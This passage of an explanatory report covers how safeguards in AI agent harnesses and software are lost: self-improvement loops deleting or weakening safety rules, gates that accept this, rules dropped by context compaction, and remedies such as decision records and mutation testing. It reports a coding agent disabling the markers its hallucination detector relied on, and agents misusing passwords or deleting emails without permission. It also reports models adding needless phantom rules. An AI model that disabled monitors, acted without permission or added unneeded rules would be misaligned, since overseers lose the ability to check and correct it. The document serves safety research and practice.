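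T is the set of safeguards in the harness, and T′ is any set that could remain after deletions. h(T′) is the harm rate with that remaining set, and τ is the 5 per cent limit. The formula gives the remaining set with a harm rate above τ that takes the fewest deletions to reach.

The limit is exceeded only when both rules are deleted, so the margin is two with both rules in place and zero with neither. Deleting either rule halves the margin to one but barely changes the agent's behaviour. To detect the loss, somebody would have to remove the remaining rule and see what happens.

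### What the gates let through

The second environment was a simulated computer operations service. Tickets asked the agent to clear out old entries, but some notes suggested a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The agent had four rules:

- touch only entries covered by the ticket
- ask the owner before deleting anything
- use administrator rights only after a permission error, and only on a named item
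- do a trial run before deleting everything that matches a pattern

The researchers ran 411 loops across the two environments, with ten kinds of gate. In 393 of the loops, their program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard at a time, usually for eight rounds, to test whether the gate would allow it. In the other 18, a model rewrote the harness freely. Most of the results therefore concern what gates accept and provide little evidence about what an AI would choose to delete.

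In the password environment, greedy gates left five of six loops unprotected, and four of those five ended with no safeguards at all. This brought no improvement on new tasks without traps, where the final harnesses solved 36 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the original.

A somewhat stricter gate split each batch in half and required the new version to be no worse on either half and better on at least one. This gate left two of six loops unprotected, while a gate with a paired significance test left none unprotected.

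The paired test ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. If the change makes no real difference, each remaining task is equally likely to favour either version. The gate accepts the new version only if a lead as large as the one observed would occur by chance at most 5 per cent of the time. If it loses none of these tasks, the new version needs to win at least five, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for four.

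The paired gate accepted only 2 of 42 masked deletions, while the greedy gate accepted 15 of 24. But the paired gate also rejected most small improvements. When a change really raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, the paired gate accepted it 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the greedy gate. A company that used the paired gate to protect its safeguards would also keep a lot of waste.

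### When deleting a safeguard raises the score

The paired test works against lucky deletions, but it doesn't protect a safeguard that really does prevent the agent from finishing some tasks. In one version of the operations environment, the agent had only three steps per ticket, and following the rules used up some of them. DeepSeek solved 30 per cent of ordinary tickets with all four rules and 100 per cent with none. The paired gate left 7 of 12 loops unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 for the greedy gate.

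The researchers then gave the agent an extra step, so that following the rules did not hinder its work, and added a controlled obstacle to one rule, which required the agent to ask the owner for permission. For some tickets, the owner never answered, so the agent could not finish. This was the only rule that was enough by itself to protect against the harm.

When the silent owners reduced success by 15 percentage points, a paired gate kept all six loops protected with batches of 20 tasks but lost all six with batches of 40. Deleting the rule would gain about three tasks in a batch of 20, which is too few to pass the test, but five or six in a batch of 40, which is enough.

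Larger batches made the gate better at detecting real gains in task success. Because the score left out harm, they also made it better at detecting safeguards whose deletion would raise the score. With batches of 120 tasks, the gate left five of six loops unprotected even when the rule lowered task success by only 3 percentage points. That result is less certain, because the researchers had only 60 different tasks and had to repeat some. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 deletions that the gate accepted in the 120-task loops. The comparison between batches of 20 and 40 tasks does not have this problem.

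When a model could rewrite the harness freely, it usually kept a rule but weakened it, a change that a reviewer who only counted rules would miss. The third password rule required the agent to check the account after logging in. One rewrite required this check only if the owner of the note was uncertain or clearly someone else. With the rewritten version as the only rule, the agent misused passwords in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent for the original wording.

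### The same harness with a weaker model

One of the stricter gates rejected any change that caused new harm in its batch, but in one loop it accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only the matching rule. The final harness led to misuse in 2.5 per cent of runs with DeepSeek, the model the loop had used, and in 57.5 per cent with the weaker Qwen3-30B.

Either rule was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner label. With Qwen3-30B, the final harnesses from the password loops that kept the label and at least one other rule led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for those without the label.

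The table compares five gates, with six loops each. The original harness had a margin of two.

| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, but rejects new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with 120 extra runs to look for harm | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
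| Greedy, but tests the loss of each remaining rule | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired significance test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The 120 extra runs kept every loop safe for DeepSeek, but one more deletion would have caused harm in five of the six final harnesses. This would matter if a company later switched to a cheaper model without retesting the harness.

However, Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, so a company would have little reason to choose it. Two more capable models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, misused passwords in at most 5 per cent of runs with the same final harness. The experiment shows that changing the model can expose a lost safeguard, but the largest effects came from models that were bad at the work.

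### Freezing the rules or testing their loss

So and colleagues tried two ways to preserve the margin. The first was to freeze the safety text by restoring the rules after every proposed rewrite. In four loops where a model could otherwise edit freely, all the final harnesses kept their rules and solved an average of 72.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 40 per cent for the original. In this environment, the agent could improve a great deal without changing its safeguards.

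The researchers also tried selective freezing in the three-step operations environment, where they froze only the rule about asking the owner. All six loops stayed protected while the gate deleted other burdensome rules, and the agent solved about 95 per cent of ordinary tickets. But the researchers knew which rule to freeze because they had measured every combination, and a firm with a hundred unexplained rules would not know which ones to freeze.

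The second remedy was a one-layer ablation audit, which removes each remaining safeguard in turn and checks that harm stays below the limit. In the two-rule example, a harness with only the matching rule would fail this audit, because removing that rule leads to misuse in 69.2 per cent of runs. The audit would therefore block the first deletion, even though that deletion seemed harmless.

These audits protected every loop in both environments, but they kept too much in the three-step environment, where the agent solved only 65 per cent of ordinary tickets. Because they test the effect of removing a rule, they can also miss a change in its wording. In all three loops that combined these audits with free rewriting, the gate allowed a model to weaken the matching rule.

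Neither remedy covers text that nobody has labelled as safety text. The researchers ran GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, three times in the password environment. All three final harnesses kept the safety rules word for word, but two had turned the format for stored notes into an instruction to log in with the saved password. DeepSeek still followed the safety rules, but Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. This is only a case study, as three GEPA runs are too few to estimate a rate.

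### Failed predictions and missing harms

Before each round of experiments, So and colleagues recorded what they expected to find. Of their 177 predictions, 113 held, 9 held in part and 49 failed. They could not score the other 6. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind their main claims met the prediction. In three of the other seven tests, the effect was in the expected direction but too small, in two it was larger than expected, and in two a gate that checked for harm protected less than they predicted.

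One of those last two failures is especially relevant to the payout hold. The researchers built a version of the operations environment with no backups, so only one rule blocked each kind of trap. They expected the gate that rejected new harm to preserve all the rules, but it left five of six loops unprotected. A batch held only about four traps, often with none of the kind that the deleted rule would have blocked. A deletion can therefore go unnoticed because a backup hides it or because the harm is rare. A larger test helps when the harm is rare, and 120 extra runs caught every dangerous deletion.

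The researchers had at first expected deletions in the password environment to bring real gains, but an early sign of this did not appear again in new data. They then concluded that luck explained most of the accepted deletions there.

The researchers warn that the experiments do not estimate how often real systems lose safeguards. They studied one harm and four rules in each of two environments, and made most of the deletions themselves. Capable models may also avoid a harm without being told to. In a simulated shop, the researchers deleted an instruction to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order or account, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The instruction was waste for DeepSeek, though it might be a safeguard for another model.

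### An agent that disabled its own detector

A self-improving system has also removed something its developers needed, though no one had arranged the deletion. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code. It reads logs of its earlier work, chooses a feature to add, and produces a new version for testing. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on one set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

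The researchers also tried to reduce hallucinations, in which the model makes something up. Their detector relied on special markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent, number 114, stopped logging the markers even though its instructions told it not to interfere with them. The detector could no longer work properly, so a drop in detected hallucinations would not have shown that the agent was hallucinating less. Hiding the detector's code from the agent did not prevent this. Another version, number 96, improved without removing the markers.

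The instructions mentioned the markers, so the logging was not an undocumented safeguard. The case is closer to one in which a payments agent lowers the number of reported frauds by deleting the code that files the reports. Keeping the logging outside the code the agent could edit would probably have helped, but a better explanation might not have.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every earlier version that still works, so anyone who discovers a bad deletion can return to a version from before it. A loop that keeps only the latest accepted harness has no earlier version to return to.

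### Loops that add rules nobody needs

Loops can also produce waste. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose from four additions to a harness. One addition blocked violations of a "special rule". Such violations were impossible in those games, and the records marked every move as legal, so the right answer was to add nothing.

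Five models each made 12 attempts per condition. When the games had no noticeable pattern, none of the 60 attempts added the useless rule. When a few games happened to contain repeated moves to the same square, 15 of the 60 did. The stated reason was that the repetition probably broke a rule, although the game had no such rule. GLM-5.1 made 11 of the 15 additions, so this was mostly one model's weakness.

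The mistake depended on three conditions, and it disappeared when the researchers removed any one of them:

- The pattern resembled a rule from real board games. Other patterns, such as moves to the corner squares, never led to the useless rule in 180 attempts.
- The instructions left open whether other rules might exist. One sentence saying that the list of rules was complete reduced the count to 0 of 60.
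- The instructions told the model that it was looking at failed games. A neutral description also reduced the count to 0 of 60.

The researchers then put the models in a loop that could add rules but not remove them, and that accepted any addition that did not lower the score. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 loops contained the useless rule. This happened even with neutral instructions and a display showing that the harness already had a perfect score. Removing the rule would not have changed the score either, so the score check did not favour a shorter harness.

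A different gate solved the problem by accepting a new rule only if the model cited a real failure that the rule would have prevented and the researchers' software confirmed it. The loops never adopted the useless rule, but they still adopted the two rules that fixed real faults. The payout hold would have passed this test because the engineer could have cited the original theft.

Outside a small game, nobody has software that can always determine whether a failure was real. The test for a real failure would also reject a sensible precaution against a fraud that has not happened yet. For such a rule, a firm could instead require a plausible account of the harm, which would still have excluded a rule against imaginary violations of a board game.

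### Rules that vanish from an agent's memory

An agent can also lose a rule that nobody has proposed to delete. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long jobs often involve context compaction, in which software replaces the agent's working history with a summary. The summary has to be written without knowing exactly what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to remove a function from one file but leave it in another. The instruction in the summary was to remove it everywhere, and the agent then broke the program.

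In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers told it to continue but did not give it permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8 per cent). Losing the instruction made harm much more likely, but the agent still behaved acceptably in most sessions without it.

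The researchers also inserted instructions into long conversations and research tasks, and found that summaries kept 17 per cent of them on average. One model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 7 and 98 per cent, depending on the material. Some of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, which may have made the instructions easier to lose.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether seven models would still follow a rule after compaction. None broke the rule while it was in full view. After compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 0 to 59 per cent. In 81 runs that Chen examined more closely, the models never broke the rule when it survived in the summary, but they broke it in 40 per cent of the runs where it did not.

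Violations of local company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models often follow the general rules without instructions, but they can learn a company's spending limit only from the text they are given. The payout hold is also a local rule.

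Chen used very short summaries, which made the problem worse. The share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88 per cent with a 300-word limit to 23 per cent with a 15-word limit. Rule-breaking also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 rarely broke a company policy after reading its own summaries, but did so in 53 per cent of runs after reading DeepSeek's.

More capable models working on realistic tasks also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, because each summary built on the last. This happened even though the instructions for writing the summaries explicitly included keeping constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average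 of 0.5 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The researchers could not attribute the cheating they observed to compaction, because it had started before the first summary.

They also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Summaries dropped 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often read its own files to work out what it is building, but a request not to touch the payment code may exist only in the conversation.

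For the two models with the largest memories, the frequency of compaction made little difference to task scores. A company that judged its summaries by those scores could easily conclude that nothing important was missing, just as a greedy gate fails to detect a lost safeguard.

One remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after every compaction. This eliminated violations in Chen's tests, and a similar method preserved over 90 per cent of instructions in tests by Wang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues instead let the agent continue from its full history for a few steps while another process writes the summary, then check that the summary contains what those steps relied on. This catches many errors that affect the current work, but it could miss a rule that will not matter for another hour.

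Stored rules also need a way to expire. An instruction not to delete emails until the user agrees should stop applying once she agrees. If the software restores the original wording after every compaction, the agent may keep asking for permission it already has.

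## Recording and recovering the reasons for rules

Nobody can tell when a stored rule should expire without knowing what it was for, and that is easiest to write down when the rule is new. The engineer who added the payout hold knew about the theft, the thief's method and the other fixes the firm had considered, and could have recorded all of it in fifteen minutes.

### A record for the payout hold

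A decision record is a short dated note of what somebody decided, why, and what would justify undoing it. The payments firm's record might look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Hold any payout above 10,000 if the seller's bank details changed in the past seven days. Staff ring the seller on the old phone number before releasing it. |
| Date | 14 March 2023 |
| Harm prevented | A thief takes over a seller's account and redirects a payout to his own bank account. |
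| Event behind the rule | Theft of 2 March 2023 (fraud report attached). No law requires the hold. |
| Assumptions | Sellers can change their own bank details online. The thief does not control the old phone number. The bank does not compare names. |
| Rejected alternative | An automatic email, because the thief might be able to read the seller's email. |
| Owner | Head of fraud prevention |
| Test | Change a test seller's bank details, request a payout of 12,000, and confirm that the software holds it until somebody logs a call. |
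| Conditions for removal | Sellers can no longer change their own bank details, or another check stops the same theft and the owner agrees to rely on that check alone. A year without fraud is not enough. |
| Review | Every March, and whenever an assumption changes |
| Later uses | June 2024: staff also listen for sellers who sound frightened or seem to be reading from a script. |

The assumptions are especially useful to a later reviewer, because she can check them one at a time. If the bank has started to compare names, she knows the hold may now be only a backup. A similar note beside the Ariane 4 code, about how fast the rocket could fly, would have given the Ariane 5 engineers an assumption to check.

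The owner is a job title because a named person may leave. The conditions for removal keep a reviewer from removing the hold after just one quiet year, but they also let somebody remove it later without repeating the whole investigation.

An agent that reads only code would still miss this record, so the four lines need a comment such as "Stops theft after an account takeover. Read decision record 41 before changing."

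Honest records also make waste easier to remove. Suppose the engineer had written that a director wanted something done by Friday, and that nobody had checked whether the hold would have stopped the theft. A later reviewer could then delete the hold with much less work.

### Practices that demand a reason

Many software teams keep architecture decision records, which Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. According to *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026), these usually contain a title, the context, the decision and its consequences. They cover large choices, such as which database to use, so a team might think a four-line hold too minor to include. Stetsenko adds that the records routinely go out of date because people have to update them separately from the code. Companies and government bodies have adopted the format, which suggests that they find it worth the effort but doesn't show that the records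 prevent bad deletions.

Some chemical plants and refineries require a reason for every alarm in the control room. Under ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, an alarm should signal a problem that needs a timely response from the operator. In a process called rationalisation, a team writes down what could cause each alarm, what would happen if the operator ignored it, and what she should do. If there is nothing for her to do, the signal should not be an alarm, though the plant may still log it.

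Answering the same questions identifies useless alarms and records the reasons for good ones. Removing the useless ones matters because too many alarms can be dangerous. British investigators found that two operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. The accident shows why a plant might want fewer alarms, but not how many accidents rationalisation prevents.

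Other industries would have to adapt the test. The payout hold would pass because staff respond to it by ringing the seller. The Therac-20's circuits stopped the beam without any response from the operator, so a reviewer would need to ask what the circuits did, not how staff responded to them.

American law regulates changes at plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required these plants to follow a written procedure, known as management of change, before they alter chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures. The procedure must cover:

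- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

This duty applies to adding a valve as well as removing one, so it does not simply favour old equipment. It can also work when the original reason has disappeared, because the engineer has to analyse what the change would do now. At the payments firm, somebody would have to record how deleting the hold would affect fraud. An agent could enter "no effect" in a second, so the firm would need a reviewer who asked for evidence.

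The law exempts a "replacement in kind", a replacement that meets the same design specification. The exemption saves a lot of paperwork, but people can misjudge what qualifies, as engineers did when they reused Ariane 4's guidance software on the faster Ariane 5.

An expiry date makes people reconsider a rule even when nobody has proposed a change. In Texas, many state agencies close on a date set by law, usually 12 years ahead, unless the legislature votes to continue them.

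But a useful rule can also expire because of a missed vote. Federal security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate had not passed an extension, although the House had voted 409 to 1 for one. A firm could safely let its newsletter approval step lapse this way. For the payout hold, the expiry date should start a review, and the hold should stay in force until its owner decides.

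### How often programmers give a reason

Programmers can record why they changed code in the commit message, the note attached to each change. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, classified 1,597 of these messages from five popular Java projects. On average, 56 per cent explained both what changed and why, though this share ranged from about 42 to 82 per cent across projects. Another 28 per cent explained only what changed, and 12 per cent explained only why.

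These figures are generous, because the researchers counted a link to a discussion as a reason and did not penalise a note for leaving out an obvious reason, such as why someone had corrected a typo.

In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 63 changes from the same five projects. They read the commit notes, code comments and linked discussions, looking for sentences that gave particular kinds of reason.

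| Information | Changes with it in any document |
|---|---|
| What the change was meant to achieve | 61 |
| Why the project needed it | 34 |
| Alternatives that developers considered | 9 |
| Side effects | 2 |
| Constraints on the choice | 0 |

The commit note explained the need for only 10 of the 63 changes. Only 3 of the 68 sets of code comments that the researchers read contained any of this information, so an agent that looked only at the code would have missed nearly all of it.

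Habits of recording reasons vary, and *CoMRAT* (2025) points out that research on reasons in commit notes covers only a few projects. The part of Linux that shuts down programs when a computer runs out of memory is an exception to the poor record. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) found that its commit notes almost always include reasons, and that on average about 61 per cent of the sentences give them.

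Better tools may lead people to record their reasons more often. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) reports that students explained both what they had changed and why in 17 per cent of the notes they wrote in a standard application, and in 76 per cent of those they wrote in a modified version. The study did not measure whether these explanations would help someone decide what to delete five years later.

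### Looking for a lost reason

Suppose the payments firm has no decision record, and a reviewer has to start from the four lines of code. The version history should show her who wrote them and when. If somebody has since reformatted them, the latest change will be the reformatting, so she will have to look further back. Once she has the date, she can search incident reports from the preceding weeks, where she could find the fraud report even if it never mentions the code.

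She should also check the firm's contracts, because an insurer might require the phone call as a condition of cover. The firm could then lose its insurance by deleting the hold, even if the original fraud had become impossible.

Finally, she can try to reach the engineer and talk to the staff who make the calls. She should ask them to describe the last payout they stopped before she asks why the hold exists, because people who don't know the reason may guess.

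Sun and colleagues give an example of a scattered explanation from the OkHttp networking software. A commit note read "Dropping ALPN support" but gave no reason. ALPN is a feature that helps two computers agree on how to communicate. A comment in the code referred to a bug in Android 4.4. Two separate discussions showed that the feature could crash programs, and one listed workarounds that developers had considered.

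Such searches took the researchers about 83 hours for the 63 changes, or 1.3 hours each, including comparing their judgements and writing summaries. A firm could be less thorough, but one with thousands of unexplained rules would still need to start with those whose loss could do the most harm.

### Reasons supplied by a language model

Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool to speed up this work. Argus collects the documents linked to a change, then uses a language model to pick out and summarise sentences about the change's goal, the need for it, and the alternatives.

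In a test on 50 changes, Argus found 93 per cent of the relevant sentences, but only 51 per cent of the sentences it selected were correct. During development, about 97 per cent of its selections about what a change was meant to achieve were correct, compared with 60 per cent of those about why the project needed it.

Despite these errors, the researchers judged the summaries accurate, and 12 programmers who tried them found them useful. The programmers were unfamiliar with the changes, so their approval is weak evidence that the explanations were true.

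No search can find a reason that nobody wrote down, and half of the 50 test changes had no recorded need. If a reviewer insists on an explanation for one of these, a model has little to go on but the code and its general knowledge. For the payout hold, it might suggest that the delay keeps the firm within the bank's limit on payment requests. The reviewer might confirm that the bank no longer has such a limit and then delete the hold. The answer "unknown" would have been safer, because she would have kept looking.

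To reduce this risk, the firm could require the model to quote a dated document for each reason and to label anything else as a guess. Argus makes this easier because it selects sentences before writing a summary. The reviewer would still have to read the quoted document, because a link can be misleading. Of the 339 documents that Sun and colleagues collected, 48 were mainly about something else.

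### Lore and PRAXIS

Stetsenko's Lore proposes that coding agents record their reasons as they work. It adds labelled lines to each commit message for constraints, rejected alternatives, what the author tested and did not test, and warnings to later programmers. One example is a warning not to narrow a deliberately broad error check before finding out how another service behaves. An agent could look up such warnings before editing a file.

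The version-control system stores the note permanently with the change it describes, but the note can still become false. "The bank does not compare names" would remain in the history even after the bank started comparing them. Lore includes a command for finding constraints that may be out of date, but somebody would still have to ask the bank whether this one is.

Stetsenko has not tested Lore but suggests a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project and only one uses it. The trial would measure, among other things, how often agents proposed ideas the project had already rejected. With only one team on each side, a difference in skill could easily look like an effect of the notes. Stetsenko also accepts that people might approve poor notes without reading them properly.

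Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tested a different system, which works out a project's unwritten conventions by having an agent practise on its code:

1. The system hides the contents of an existing function and asks the agent to write its own version.
2. It runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ.
3. After the agent has revised its version, the system turns what the agent learned into short notes with evidence and a confidence score.
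4. It attaches the notes to the relevant parts of the program and displays them whenever an agent opens that code.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRAXIS solved 32.1 per cent of a set of specialised programming tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the best rival system and 19.1 per cent for the same agent without PRAXIS. These percentages are consistent with a set of 131 tasks, so the lead over the best rival would be only six tasks. The benefit varied by model, from 1.5 percentage points with Qwen3.6-Plus to almost 27 with GPT-5.5.

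Practice and timing both seemed to matter. Success fell to 27.5 per cent when the notes came from reading the code without practising on it, and to 28.2 per cent when the system found notes by text search instead of showing them as the agent opened the code.

PRAXIS might help protect the payout hold. An agent writing its own payout function would probably leave the hold out, and the comparison would reveal the difference if an input included a recent change of bank details. But the resulting note would explain only that large payouts wait after such a change, without mentioning the thief. The method also treats the existing code as correct, so it would be just as likely to preserve a useless hold.

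### Why longer instructions may not help

A simpler way to inform an agent is to put guidance in a file, often called AGENTS.md, that it reads at the start of every job. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four combinations of agent and model. The tests used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none.

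On the 138 tasks, the developers' files improved success by an average of 2.4 per cent, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 per cent. Files written by language models reduced success by 2 per cent, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23 per cent.

The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, for example, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which made the work more expensive but not noticeably more successful.

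Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. The study covered only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that it had a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

Both studies measured whether agents completed programming tasks, not whether a written reason stops an agent from deleting a safeguard. On that measure, the payments agent would succeed by deleting the hold. The results are a good reason to avoid long general guides, especially ones that repeat what an agent can learn from the code, but they are much weaker evidence against a short warning about something an agent can't learn from the code.

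One of Khatri's projects included such a warning to agents, that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it. Khatri found this pattern in a later, exploratory analysis, and it appeared with only one agent on one project.

Wynter's experiment also suggests that agents benefit from specific information at the right moment. When a checker showed them where the code broke a project rule, the three models produced working repairs in 69 to 93 per cent of runs, compared with 26 to 46 per cent without it. Working alone, they did well on defects visible in the code but badly on architectural rules. However, somebody had to supply those rules, so a checker would not reveal the purpose of the payout hold.

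### The limits of a good record

Even a complete record needs maintenance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining agents' instruction files as carefully as software settings, and reports errors in its author's own systems. One file gave three inconsistent counts of the skills in a library, and the number of rules in a checking tool did not match its description. A wrong count may do little harm, but if a record wrongly states that the bank checks names, somebody could delete the only safeguard.

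Maintenance also takes time. If each rule's yearly review took 15 minutes, a firm with 1,000 rules would spend 250 hours a year on them. The firm would do better to keep full records only for rules that might prevent serious harm and write a one-line comment for the rest.

A good record can help an obsolete rule survive, because a vivid account of a theft may persuade people to keep the rule after such a theft has become impossible. Recording the rule's assumptions and removal conditions reduces this danger only if somebody checks them.

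A record also doesn't prove that a rule still works. The lead reminder at the Boston hospital had an obvious purpose, but it still disappeared for more than two years. A reviewer could learn from a record of the payout hold which theft to simulate, but she would have to run the simulation to find out whether the hold still stopped it.

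## Testing what a rule does before removing it

Simulating a theft is one of several ways to find out what a rule does now. Most work even if nobody knows why the rule exists. Some show only that the system's behaviour has changed, while others show whether the rule stops a particular harm.

### Recording present behaviour

A characterisation test records what a system does now, so that engineers can detect later changes in its behaviour. To write one for the payout hold, an engineer changes a test seller's bank details, requests a payout of 12,000, sees that the software holds it, and saves that as the expected result. She doesn't need to know about the original fraud. If an agent later deletes the hold, the payout goes straight through and the test fails.

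Software can generate these tests from a running program. *Observation-based unit test generation at Meta* (Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen, a tool that records the inputs and outputs of code in the Instagram app, then writes tests that expect the same output from the same input. In the second half of 2023, 518 of these tests blocked 5,702 proposed changes. That figure overstates the number of bugs prevented, because engineers often submit rough versions to see what fails, and other tests may have caught some of the same problems.

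In a second, more convincing trial, the researchers undid the repairs for 16 faults that had held up new releases of the app. TestGen's tests caught 13 of the faults. However, all 16 caused crashes, which are easier to detect than a payout that arrives too soon.

If a change fails one of TestGen's tests, the engineer can fix her code, accept the new behaviour with one click, or delete the test. A reviewer who thought the payout hold was waste would probably accept its removal. The test shows that the hold was deleted, but someone still has to decide whether that was a mistake.

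*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) points out that characterisation tests also preserve bugs. A test based on Levi's instruction card would have required 23 drops. The same work warns that code for supposedly impossible conditions is hard to test this way and recommends that a person examine it. A recording of normal business would include the payout hold, which runs every day, but not an emergency freeze that nobody has ever used.

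*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) warns that expected values copied from a single run may reflect temporary conditions rather than what the business wants. The tool it describes combines recorded traffic with a plain description of what the user is trying to do. In nine months at a large internet company, engineers adopted 2,730 of the 3,196 tests the tool produced, or 85 per cent. But if a rule's purpose has been forgotten, nobody can supply the description the tool needs.

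A conformance suite is a larger set of tests that both the old and the new version of a system have to pass. Infrastructure as Code, a software blog, reports on a retreat where programmers discussed replacing systems written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language. Several had first built conformance suites from what the old system did in daily use. When the tests disagreed with the written specification, they trusted the tests, because the specification contained only what somebody had remembered to write down. These accounts are anonymous, but the WordPress experiment by Mahmud and colleagues shows how comparing old and new versions can help. Gemini 2.5 Pro modernised a function that compares texts, and the new code looked fine but failed one of the four checks for its file.

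### Deleting a check to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how much a set of tests would notice:

1. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as deleting a check.
2. It runs the tests.
3. If a test fails, the tests have detected the change. If they all pass, the change has survived.
4. The tool restores the program and tries another change.

The payments firm's tests all still pass when the payout hold is deleted. This shows a gap in the tests and is not evidence that the hold is waste. A failing test would not prove that the hold is valuable either, because the test might only check that the software still delays payouts.

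Tests miss many deletions, even in well-tested software. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) emptied functions that the tests ran in 21 Java projects, one function at a time. No test failed for 2,540 of the 28,808 functions (9 per cent). The share ranged from 1 to 46 per cent across projects.

One of these functions rejected calls that supplied too few values. Six tests ran it, but always with enough values, so it never rejected anything. Another function sped up a program that solves logic problems. It ran in 68 tests, but they checked only the answers, which were the same without it. An agent that deleted every function the tests passed without would have removed a safeguard and slowed the program down.

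The researchers showed 101 of the functions to the projects' lead developers, who thought only 30 deserved more tests. The developers were generally not interested in testing debugging messages or trivial code, but one team wanted better tests for input checks. Code that can be removed unnoticed includes both important and unimportant code, and test results alone are not enough to tell them apart.

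*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (Beller, Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports an even larger gap at Facebook, where the company's tests missed more than half of over 15,000 small changes. The researchers showed some of the changes to 26 developers, and all but two agreed that the tests were lacking.

A common measure of testing is coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research that found no strong link between coverage and a test suite's ability to find faults, once the researchers had allowed for the number of tests. A test can run all four lines of the payout hold but check only that the seller eventually receives the money.

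Mutation testing is a better guide. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed (*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, 2021). For 70 per cent of the bugs, mutation testing would have made at least one change to the faulty code that the old tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. A developer who saw that missed change might have written the missing test in time to catch the bug.

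The researchers also examined 50 of the bugs the method missed. In 23 cases, no obvious kind of small change resembled the bug, for example because the fault was in a configuration setting. In 14 cases, the tool's existing types of change were too limited. For instance, the tool did not delete `return` statements, because deleting them often causes other problems. Many safeguards work by returning early when something looks wrong, as the check in Linux's tun driver was supposed to. A firm looking for untested safeguards should therefore make sure its tool covers early returns.

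Recording how a program behaves in use can fill some of the gaps in its tests. In *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020), Tiwari, Zhang and colleagues recorded three programs under realistic use and turned the recordings into tests for 86 poorly tested functions. The new tests improved the testing of 53 of them. The method could not help with functions that never ran during the recording, or with checks against dangers that did not arise during it.

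Passing tests does not show that a deletion is safe, because tests cover only the problems that somebody thought to test or that happened during a recording. If everyone has forgotten why a safeguard exists, there is a good chance that nobody wrote a test for the harm it prevents.

### Waiting for a real fraud

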